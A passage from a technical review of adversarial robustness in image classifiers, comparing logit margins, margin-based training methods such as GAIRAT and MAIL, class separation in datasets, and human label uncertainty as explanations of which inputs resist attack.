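| Target | One network, or four at once | Transfer between seven networks | The network that gives the score |
| Measure of success | F1 on robust images, often very rare | Correlation with perturbation size | Agreement between whole rankings |
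| Result | 0.026 to 0.501 with FGSM | −0.64 with PGD | τ of 0.68 to 0.85 on 30 CIFAR models |

Training probably accounts for part of the difference, since the logit margin is less informative on ordinary networks. But scores based on probabilities can still be useful on these networks, as the correlation of −0.64 shows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with FGSM, the target's confidence was also better than the detector at identifying images that were robust on the target.

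The choice of score matters because "uncertainty" can refer to several quantities. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists the logit margin, the loss and the entropy of the predicted probabilities as separate measures for choosing individual training inputs. Two images can have the same confidence, with a probability of 0.6 for the top class, but different logit margins. If a single rival class has the remaining 0.4, the margin is about 0.4. If eight rivals have 0.05 each, it is about 2.5.

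Softmax also compresses differences between very confident predictions. With two classes, a logit margin above about 17 gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. Images with margins of 20 and 40 then have the same confidence. Such ties matter most when searching for the few most robust images.

The choice of what to predict may matter more than either. Ngnawé and colleagues used a model's margin to predict robustness on that same model. A universally robust image must also resist attack on three other networks, and the score does not include their confidence. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the target network's confidence had an F1 of 0.501 for images robust on that network and 0.030 for images robust on all four.

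Rarity explains only part of that drop. Suppose a score separates robust images from the others with an AUROC of 95%, and its values are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups. Its best F1 would be about 0.88 if half the images were robust and about 0.42 if 1% were. The F1 scores of 0.026 and 0.030 are much lower than 0.42, so one network's confidence is a poor predictor of which images resist attack on all four.

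The logit margin may carry over better between adversarially trained models of the same design. In single-step adversarial training, a network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. Pan recorded the order in which 1,000 images became vulnerable during such a collapse and found that images with small logit margins tended to fail first. The correlation between logit margin and order of failure had a magnitude of 0.54 in one training run and 0.58 in another. When Pan used the margins from one run to predict the order in the other, the magnitude fell to 0.45.

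## Training experiments that change margins and neighbourhoods

Multiplying every logit of a trained network by 10 makes every logit margin ten times larger, so the cat photograph's rises from 1.5 to 15, but no decision boundary moves and every input margin stays the same. A correlation between logit margins and resistance therefore doesn't show that raising logit margins would raise resistance. To find out, researchers have to change the margins or the neighbourhoods through training and then attack the resulting network.

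Scaling a network's logits can make it look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits of several CIFAR-10 networks by 10 inside a 20-step PGD attack. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network rose from a reported 46.73% under the ordinary attack to 52.61% under the scaled one, and that of a network trained on milder attacked examples rose from 46.79% to 68.63%. Accuracy rose because the scaling weakened the attack through gradient masking, not because the networks became more robust. Tests of methods that change logit margins therefore need an attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, such as the DLR attack in AutoAttack.

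### Raising the logit margin directly

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two penalties to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − m(x))² + 0.5 · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)).

Here m(x) is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, x̃ is a slightly noisy or blurred copy of the image, and the KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two images differ. The first penalty applies only while m(x) is below 1. The second discourages predictions that change steeply with the input, at least in random directions.

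On CIFAR-100, the average logit margin rose by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the average length of the logit vector rose by only about 6%, from 12.4 to 13.1. Multiplying the logits by a constant would have raised both by the same percentage, so the method did more than rescale them. Khazem also estimated the slope from random noise, and it fell from 4.87 to 3.52. Together with the larger margin, this more than doubled the ratio of margin to slope. However, the paper gives the same two margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for two different networks, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. The slope in random directions can also be far lower than the slope an attacker finds.

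Khazem tested the networks on common corruptions such as noise, fog and compression, but not on adversarial attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.2% for one network and from 40.5% to 42.7% for another. Some of these corruptions resemble the noise and blur used in training. For a third network, the gains were 0.8 percentage points on weather corruptions and 1.3 on digital corruptions, neither of which overlaps with the training changes. These tests suit Khazem's claim, which concerns corruptions and not adversarial perturbations, but they don't show whether the larger logit margins would help against an attack.

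*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did use an attack. Its method targets correct predictions with a small logit margin and predictions that are already wrong. A margin counts as small if it is below the 25th percentile of the logit margins on perturbed validation inputs. For each true class, the method adds up the probability that these predictions give to each wrong class. It then penalises the strongest systematic pattern in the resulting table, such as several dog breeds all losing probability to the same other breed.

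They applied the penalty while adapting CLIP to three image datasets with 16 training images per class, and tested the result with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. The quantity that the penalty targets fell on every dataset, but accuracy under attack hardly changed:

| Dataset | Without the penalty | With the penalty, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 22.66% | 22.28–22.73% |
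| Pets | 20.34% | 20.70–20.82% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 64.60% | 64.72–64.75% |

The largest gain was about half a percentage point, smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than one point. The attack used an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but a stronger attack is hardly needed to judge differences this small. Li and colleagues also tested language models on multiple-choice questions with typing errors, distracting text or a new format. Accuracy on the worst answer option rose in 16 of 18 comparisons. Nobody had searched for the most damaging typing errors, so this result concerns ordinary disturbances.

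### Pulling features of one class together

Wang and colleagues, who had found purer neighbourhoods around the images that survived their ASK attack, also trained networks to keep attacked images close to their own class. Their method, ASK-Defense, attacks each training image in two ways. One attack raises the cross-entropy of the network's output, as in ordinary adversarial training. The other raises the ASK loss at a hidden layer. Training then minimises

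Σ over (x, y) of [ L_CE(x + δ₁, y) + λ · L_ASK(x + δ₂, y) ],

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two perturbations. The second term falls as the attacked image's features become more similar to those of reference images from its own class and less similar to those of other classes. The reference images are a sample from each class and not the image's nearest neighbours, so the loss pulls the image towards its class as a whole. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 and applied the second term at the fourth convolutional block.

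They compared it with adversarial training alone and with adversarial training plus the soft nearest neighbour loss, an older penalty that also groups features by class but needs no second attack. The table gives accuracies in percent at a budget of 8/255. PGD attacked the ordinary output, and the ASK attack targeted a vote among neighbours at the fourth block.

| Training | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, vote | Imagenette, output | Imagenette, vote |
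|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 31.65 | 36.7 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| With soft nearest neighbour loss | 30.9 | 41.7 | 23.1 | 30.3 |
| ASK-Defense | 40.36 | 43.6 | 29.9 | 30.6 |

The results for the ordinary output matter most here, because a network trained to minimise the ASK loss should do well against an attack that maximises it. ASK-Defense raised the ordinary output's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.7 percentage points, even though that output doesn't depend on neighbours.

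Grouping the features by class seems to explain only part of the gain, and training on a second set of attacked images may explain much of the rest. The soft nearest neighbour loss produced 5.0 of the 6.9 points of improvement in the CIFAR-10 vote, but none of the improvement in the ordinary output. On Imagenette it produced about a third of the improvement in the output. The two losses also differ in form, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A better control would train on both sets of attacked images with cross-entropy alone. Wang and colleagues don't report whether neighbourhoods became purer after training, so purer neighbourhoods may not be the reason for the gain.

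Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, rearranged the features without using any attacked images. They divide the feature vector into equal blocks, one per class, and penalise each image for activity outside the block of its class:

penalty = average of h(j)² over all features j outside the block.

With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features and the remaining 12 should stay near zero. If the penalty works perfectly, images of different classes have feature vectors at right angles to each other.

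On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the method improved image retrieval, which tests whether the images closest to a given one in feature space share its class. This is close to measuring neighbourhood purity. The networks also kept more accuracy than ordinary ones under Gaussian noise and the single-step attack FGSM, but did about as well as them under PGD with 20 steps. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement does not change the network's local curvature in a way that resists iterative attacks.

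Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing purity directly, and purer neighbourhoods did not make images resistant to the strongest attack tested. Samanta and colleagues prove a safe distance for such features, but it applies to changes in the features, not in the pixels. However, the comparison used networks without adversarial training, and few images resist PGD on such networks at the usual budgets. Purer neighbourhoods might still help a network that already limits how far an attack can move its features.

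### Moving the decision boundary away from each example

Increasing an input margin makes the input more robust by definition, but training can't simply maximise a quantity that has no formula. Ding and colleagues (2020) found an indirect way in max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. For correctly classified examples, the method minimises

max(0, d_max − d(x)),

which rewards a larger input margin until it reaches a chosen limit d_max. Misclassified examples contribute their ordinary loss instead. To increase d(x), MMA searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the label and then adjusts the network to raise the true class's score at that point. The point is then on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary has moved away from the example there.

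Each example therefore gets its own perturbation budget. Suppose the cat photograph has an input margin of 2/255 and a truck has one of 20/255. Ordinary adversarial training attacks both at 8/255, which takes the cat far past the boundary and leaves the truck well short of it. MMA trains on the cat at about 2/255 and on the truck at about 20/255, where their boundaries are. The cat's budget grows with its margin. However, if the search misses a smaller successful perturbation, training moves the wrong part of the boundary.

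Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, study how the boundary moves during training. Let g be the lead of the true class in logits, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an example x, where g = 0. If the network's parameters θ change at a rate θ′, the input margin changes at the rate

d′(x) = [∇θ g(x̂) · θ′] / ‖∇x g(x̂)‖,

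with the dual norm in the denominator. The numerator is the rate at which the lead grows at the boundary point, and the denominator is the slope of the lead there, as in the certificates.

The formula's value can be positive for one example and negative for another in the same training step. If a cat and a dog lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, raising the cat score for every input moves the boundary away from the cat and towards the dog. Xu and colleagues found that during ordinary adversarial training the boundary moved away from some vulnerable examples and closer to others. Their method prioritises increasing the smallest margins.

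These two methods produced DI0 and XU80, the models on which Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin ranked inputs poorly. Training can therefore make a network robust without making its logit margins a good guide to which inputs resist attack.

### Giving vulnerable examples more weight

Another approach keeps the same attack but changes how much weight each example gets in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all attacked examples. In their experiments, networks that easily fit every clean CIFAR-10 image still made errors on attacked training images after 100 passes through the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore want the network to use its capacity on examples near the decision boundary.

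Their method, GAIRAT, measures nearness by the number of PGD steps κ for which an image keeps its correct label, out of a maximum of K. The weight of the image is

w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

which training then rescales within each batch. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that flips after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that flips after seven has a weight of 0.02. An image that survives all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, so the network practically ignores it.

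The method seemed to work, as a large CIFAR-10 network reportedly kept 53.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, against 46.73% with ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues retrained the network and multiplied its logits by 10 inside the attack, and its accuracy fell to 43.89%. Under a longer attack with five random starts, the same scaling lowered accuracy from 50.32% to 43.27%. Running more PGD steps alone had not exposed the problem, since even 200 small steps barely lowered the accuracy.

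The same scaling had weakened the attack on the other networks. A likely explanation is that GAIRAT's probabilities were too evenly spread. Suppose the cat has a probability of 0.3, the dog 0.2 and eight other classes 0.0625 each. The gradient of the cross-entropy then pushes the image towards the dog with a weight of 0.2 and towards the other eight with a combined weight of 0.5, although the dog's boundary may be the easiest to cross. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the dog's probability more than 100,000 times that of any other wrong class, so the attack concentrates on the dog.

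Later results from a different team than the one behind ASK fit this explanation. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested GAIRAT with more attacks and proposed an alternative called MAIL. The table gives average accuracies in percent over five training runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
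|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT beat adversarial training by 5.9 percentage points under PGD but trailed it by 11.6 points under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class, also lowered GAIRAT's accuracy far more than PGD did. On a larger network, GAIRAT scored 58.74% under PGD and 40.30% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training scored 49.43% and 48.46%. ASK-Defense's 8.7-point lead under PGD is about as large as the lead GAIRAT lost on the larger network, and ASK-Defense has not been similarly tested with AutoAttack.

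How badly GAIRAT fails varies between settings. Hitaj and colleagues mention that the original model, which was also trained on additional images labelled by another model, kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. They did not test whether the additional images caused the higher accuracy.

### Probability margins in place of attack steps

GAIRAT's problems may come partly from counting attack steps. Wang and colleagues describe one image that survived 50 steps of PGD because the search stalled at about the 14th. A version of the attack with momentum and adjustable steps caused a misclassification at the 15th. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as one of the safest in the dataset. The count also has only a few possible values, and some images that reached the maximum of ten needed more training.

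MAIL instead weights each image by the true class's probability margin, PM, on its attacked version. The weight is 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − β))), so it rises as the margin falls. With adversarial training, Wang and colleagues set γ to 10 and β to −0.5. An attacked image with a margin of −0.8 then gets about 140 times the weight of one on the decision boundary, where the margin is 0. The method therefore gives more weight to images that the attack has pushed far across the boundary than to those near it.

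MAIL, which replaces attack steps with probability margins, removed most of the damage but did not make the network more robust than ordinary adversarial training did. It scored 6.3 points higher than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. On the larger network, it scored 9.4 points higher under PGD and 1.4 points lower under AutoAttack. If Wang and colleagues had tested only with PGD, emphasising images with small class margins would have looked like a clear success.

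The combination with TRADES is more promising. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points on ResNet-18 and by 0.5 on the larger network, but accuracy on clean images fell by more than two points on both. Here γ is 2 and β is 0, so an image with a probability margin of −0.8 gets only 1.7 times the weight of one with a margin of zero. The milder weights may explain why the gain persisted under AutoAttack, but so may TRADES, since Wang and colleagues changed both at once.

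### Choosing which examples to attack in training

Selective adversarial training goes further and attacks only some of the training images, mainly to save time. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues choose the images around which the network seems least stable. They alter each image by flipping, shifting, distorting or partly erasing it, and compute

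‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖₂ / ‖x − x̃‖₂,

the change in the logits divided by the change in the pixels, with a small constant added to the denominator. The 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores in each batch then undergo a PGD attack, and the network trains on clean versions of the others.

They argue that the logit margin can't identify such images, and prove that an input can have an arbitrarily large logit margin and an arbitrarily steep slope at once. Their example is a linear classifier whose logit margin is A at the input and falls by n per unit of distance, where A and n can both be as large as one likes. But the distance to the boundary is A/n, and their score measures something like n and ignores A.

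The experiments compared this choice with choosing the examples that had the smallest logit margins and with choosing examples at random. The table gives accuracy in percent under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, with 20% of each batch attacked during training.

| Images attacked in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Chosen by logit margin | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
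| Chosen by local stability | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |
| All images | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |

Choosing images by logit margin was no better than choosing at random on CIFAR-10, better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Even a logit margin that identifies vulnerable images may not identify the most useful ones to train on.

The advantage of local stability is less certain than the table suggests. Asante and colleagues tested only against PGD, and GAIRAT also looked better than full adversarial training until researchers tried other attacks. Their comparison is also weak because full adversarial training reached only 36.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 73.87% on clean images, whereas Wang and colleagues obtained 48.91% and 84.86% with a network of similar size and the same perturbation budget of 8/255 in training. Asante and colleagues may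 therefore have stopped full adversarial training before it had learned as much as it could. If so, their method could have scored higher because it learns faster, not because it makes the final network more robust.

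## What class separation and human labels say about the limits

If a change of 8/255 could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, no training method could make a classifier robust to such changes on the cat without making it misclassify the dog. How much robustness is possible therefore depends partly on the data, especially on how close the classes are to each other.

### How far apart the classes lie

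Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from images to their nearest neighbour of a different class in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, or 54/255. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220, or 56/255. The usual perturbation budget, 8/255, is a seventh of that distance. In the other datasets, the gap was at least three times the usual budget, apart from a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels.

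They prove that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose every possible member of one class is at least 2r from every possible member of any other, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest possible member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. If the collected images fully represented their classes, r would be about 27/255 for CIFAR-10.

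Closeness to another class therefore can't by itself explain why an attack at 8/255 flips one image and not another, since neither image gets close to a known example of another class. Images nearer to another class may still be more fragile on average, but the explanation would also have to include where the network draws its boundary in the wide space between classes. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. The most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them.

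Their measurements cover only the images in the dataset. A picture halfway between a cat and a dog could exist even if the dataset doesn't contain one. The ℓ∞ norm is also a crude measure of separation, because a difference of 54 in a single colour value puts two otherwise identical images 54/255 apart.

### Nearest neighbours against adversarial training

If the gap between classes is so wide, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image might resist attack well. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared this classifier with TRADES on 135 two-class tasks, one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they ran TRADES with recommended settings and with the best of 600 settings for each pair. The table gives average accuracies in percent over the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs.

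| Test | Nearest neighbour | TRADES, recommended | TRADES, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 75.1 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| Test images, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| Test images, ℓ2 budget of 1.74 | 53.0 | 14.1 | 27.9 |
| Training images, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 100 | 61.6 | 74.6 |

The perfect score on training images follows from the gap between classes, because each training image is its own nearest neighbour. On test images, tuned TRADES did better under the norm it was trained on, and the nearest-neighbour classifier did better under the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 test is strictly harder, because a budget of 1.74 allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget allows, plus many that concentrate the change on a few pixels. Hagai and Weiss nevertheless describe the ℓ2 perturbations as only slightly different from those in training.

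The nearest-neighbour figures may also be too high. Hagai and Weiss report that 85% of MNIST test images survived an ℓ2 budget of 8.4. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier for the digits 0 and 8, successful perturbations averaged only 2.494 in size, so at most 30% of the images could need one larger than 8.4. The results are hard to reconcile unless the two studies scaled their pixels differently, and the same doubt applies to the CIFAR-10 figures.

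The nearest-neighbour classifier has a clean accuracy of 75%, so it gets a quarter of the test images wrong without any attack. It misclassifies them because, although they all lie far from the other class, their own class is just as far away. The guaranteed radius is half the difference between the distances to the two classes, and class separation puts a lower limit only on the distance to the other class.

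### How crowded a neighbourhood is

The difference between those two distances tends to shrink when an input has many neighbours at nearly the same distance. Local intrinsic dimension measures this crowding. It equals m at an input if the number of examples within a small distance t of that input grows in proportion to t^m. The k-th nearest neighbour is then about k^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest.

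Suppose the 50 nearest neighbours of a photograph are all cats and the 51st is a dog. Purity is 1 whatever the local dimension m. If m = 2, the dog is about 7.1 times as far away as the nearest cat, and the guaranteed radius for a single-nearest-neighbour classifier is 3.1 times the distance to that cat. If m = 20, the dog is only 1.22 times as far away, and the radius is 0.11 times the distance to the cat. A pure neighbourhood therefore offers much less protection, relative to the distances between examples, when the local dimension is high.

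*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) analyses how far an input must move to change the ranking of its neighbours. This distance shrinks, relative to the other distances involved, as the local dimension grows. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) derives the full probability distribution of the relative movement and shows that it also varies less between cases when the dimension is high.

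Local intrinsic dimension is useful as an indicator for single inputs because it needs only distances. But without labels, it can't show whether a class border is nearby. The theory also concerns searches that rank examples by distance, whereas a neural network doesn't compare its input with stored examples. Because the result is about relative movement, an input in a high-dimensional neighbourhood may still have a large margin if all its neighbours are far away.

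### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Proofs that no classifier can be robust also rely on high dimension. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value, each running from 0 to 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the other classes fill at least half. In high dimensions, almost every point of the cube lies a short distance from any set that large.

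Let U be the highest density that class c reaches anywhere, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly over the cube. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability that a random image of class c is either misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, this is 93%. The shape of the decision boundary makes no difference, so better training can't help.

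Real images, however, are far from evenly spread. If U is above about 15, the bound at a budget of 0.5 falls below zero and guarantees nothing. A class spread evenly over half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values would already have a U of 2^3072, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε exceeded 18. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, this form of the bound guarantees nothing even with U = 1. The theorem therefore does not contradict the robust classifier of Yang and colleagues, which relies on data with wide gaps.

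Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more dimensions by itself reduces robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the ℓ2 perturbation budget grows by a factor of b, as the length of the image vectors does. Ordinary networks became more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the proof predicted.

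Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, even though the enlarged digits have slightly more dimensions (3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube. They say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

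### Where people disagree about the label

Zhang and Evans use an example in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* to show why a limit that ignores the labels can be unrealistic. The usual calculation assumes that a classifier makes some minimum share of errors, and finds the region where those errors would leave the fewest other inputs open to adversarial perturbation. If the data form two round clusters with one class each, that region is on the far side of one cluster, away from the border between the classes. No sensible classifier would make its errors there, because every input in that region clearly belongs to the same class.

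Their remedy is to consider only errors in regions where people are uncertain. They use CIFAR-10H, which records how a group of people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of votes for the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label).

This uncertainty is 1 minus a class margin, computed from people's votes instead of a network's probabilities. If 96% of people call a photograph a cat and 4% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.08. A value of 1 means a tie, and anything higher means that another label got more votes than the assigned one. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1.

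Robust models tend to fail on ambiguous images. The images that leading RobustBench models misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans therefore required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 in the region of errors. For classifiers with at least 8% error on clean images, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. The model that Bunzel lists as the most robust now reaches 75.28%, which closes much of the gap to the 82% limit.

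The 82% limit is an estimate, not a proven ceiling. It comes from a search for the region of errors that exposes the fewest other images, and a better search could raise the limit by finding a region that exposes fewer. A future model could also exceed it if its errors followed a different pattern.

Zhang and Evans let a robust model decline to answer on the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. This gives a rough estimate that only 30 of the 200 excluded images (15%) had resisted the attack, so very ambiguous images are much more fragile than others.

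But they are also rare. The model failed under attack on about 4,050 of the 10,000 test images, and only about 170 of those were among the 200 excluded images. Even if every image with an uncertainty above 0.1 had failed, more than 2,000 failures would remain among images that people label almost unanimously. Disagreement between people can therefore explain some of the fragile images, but probably not most.

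### When resistance is a mistake

Counting an unchanged label as a success, as this report has done so far, is reasonable only if the perturbed image still belongs to its original class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, called an invariance-based adversarial example, in which someone changes an image within the budget so that people see a different class but the model's label stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly robust models still classify it as a 3.

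They made such images automatically by taking an MNIST digit, finding the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moving the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

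| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. This comparison used only about 20 images, but across networks trained at a series of budgets, agreement with people also fell as the training budget grew.

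Certificates don't prevent this. One MNIST model had certificates for 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificates are mathematically valid, but for some of these images they guarantee a wrong answer.

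These results also suggest that the gap between classes in a dataset may overstate how far an image can change before its class does. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, which suggests that any change below about 0.37 is safe. But people assigned a different class to about a fifth of the digits after a change of 0.3. Images in a dataset can be far apart even when recognisable images that nobody collected lie between them.

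Perturbation budgets for MNIST are unusually large, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is probably small enough to leave most photographs recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. A model whose answers stayed the same under changes that large would appear extremely robust but often be wrong.

### A separate budget for each input

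The smallest change that gives an image a new true class differs from image to image, so a single perturbation budget may require too little robustness for one image and too much for another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with four points in a plane. Two points of opposite classes on the left are 0.2 apart, and two others on the right are 1.1 apart. Because the left pair is so close, no classifier can label all four points correctly and keep every label fixed within a radius above 0.1. But a classifier that satisfies a radius of 0.1 may place its decision boundary as close as 0.1 to a point on the right that could have had a margin of 0.55.

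They propose to give each example a radius of

c × (distance to the nearest example with a different label).

If c is at most 1/2, the regions around two examples with different labels don't overlap, so no point has to be given both labels. This is because neither radius can exceed s/2 when the examples are a distance s apart. Chowdhury and Urner suggest training on points drawn from these regions, and prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grows, provided that each input has only one possible label. Like max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method gives each example its own budget, but it sets the budget using the labels of other examples, while MMA uses the network's current boundary.

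Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, describe the ideal classifier that a method for maximizing robustness would approach with unlimited data. For two classes, an input's safe region contains every point closer to that input than to any possible input of the other class. The ideal classifier keeps the same label throughout each safe region and is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier. No equally accurate classifier can keep its label constant over larger regions around every input at once.

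Voting among k neighbours approaches this ideal if k grows faster than log n, where n is the number of training examples, while k/n tends to zero. If k grows no faster than log n, the vote can fail to approach it. For this type of robustness, this largely settles the question Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left open about values of k between a constant and √(d n log n). It doesn't establish which k is large enough for a particular dataset.

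Both proposals use an input's neighbourhood to decide how robust the input should be, whereas purity uses it to predict how robust the input is. The proposals also depend on how distance is measured. With c = 1/2 and the ℓ∞ norm, every CIFAR-10 training image would get a budget of at least 27/255. That is more than three times the usual budget and above the 25/255 that can mislead people. A smaller c would lower every budget in proportion, including those of images that could safely have a larger one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

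### How much of the input space a class fills

A model may also be fragile because it assigns too many inputs to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the region of inputs that a model assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of, say, "cat", until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

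The participation ratio measures how many directions the images vary in. If λ(j) is the variance along the j-th principal direction, it equals

(Σ λ(j))² / Σ λ(j)²,

which is 10 when the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. With limited samples it gives only a lower bound for large dimensions.

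| Images | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20–24 |
| Region of the most robust models | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | 500 or more |

The ordinary network's "cat" region thus extends in nearly all of the 3,072 available directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower in dimension and lay farther from random noise.

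The two findings are not fully independent, because a short distance almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. Every sample begins as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and a sample that reaches the region after a short move is still mostly noise. The 0.9 threshold also affects models differently. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% probability to the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so the region excludes many ordinary photographs. Multiplying a network's logits by 10 would enlarge its region without changing any input margin.

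Differences between classes follow the same pattern as differences between models. In one of the most robust networks, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from these regions looked like recognisable animals, while samples from regions of much higher dimension looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues compare models and classes, not single inputs. Within one model, the "cat" region is the same for every photograph of a truck, so its dimension can't explain why one photograph resists attack and another doesn't. The distance from each photograph to the region could help explain this, but that distance is nearly the same as the input margin.
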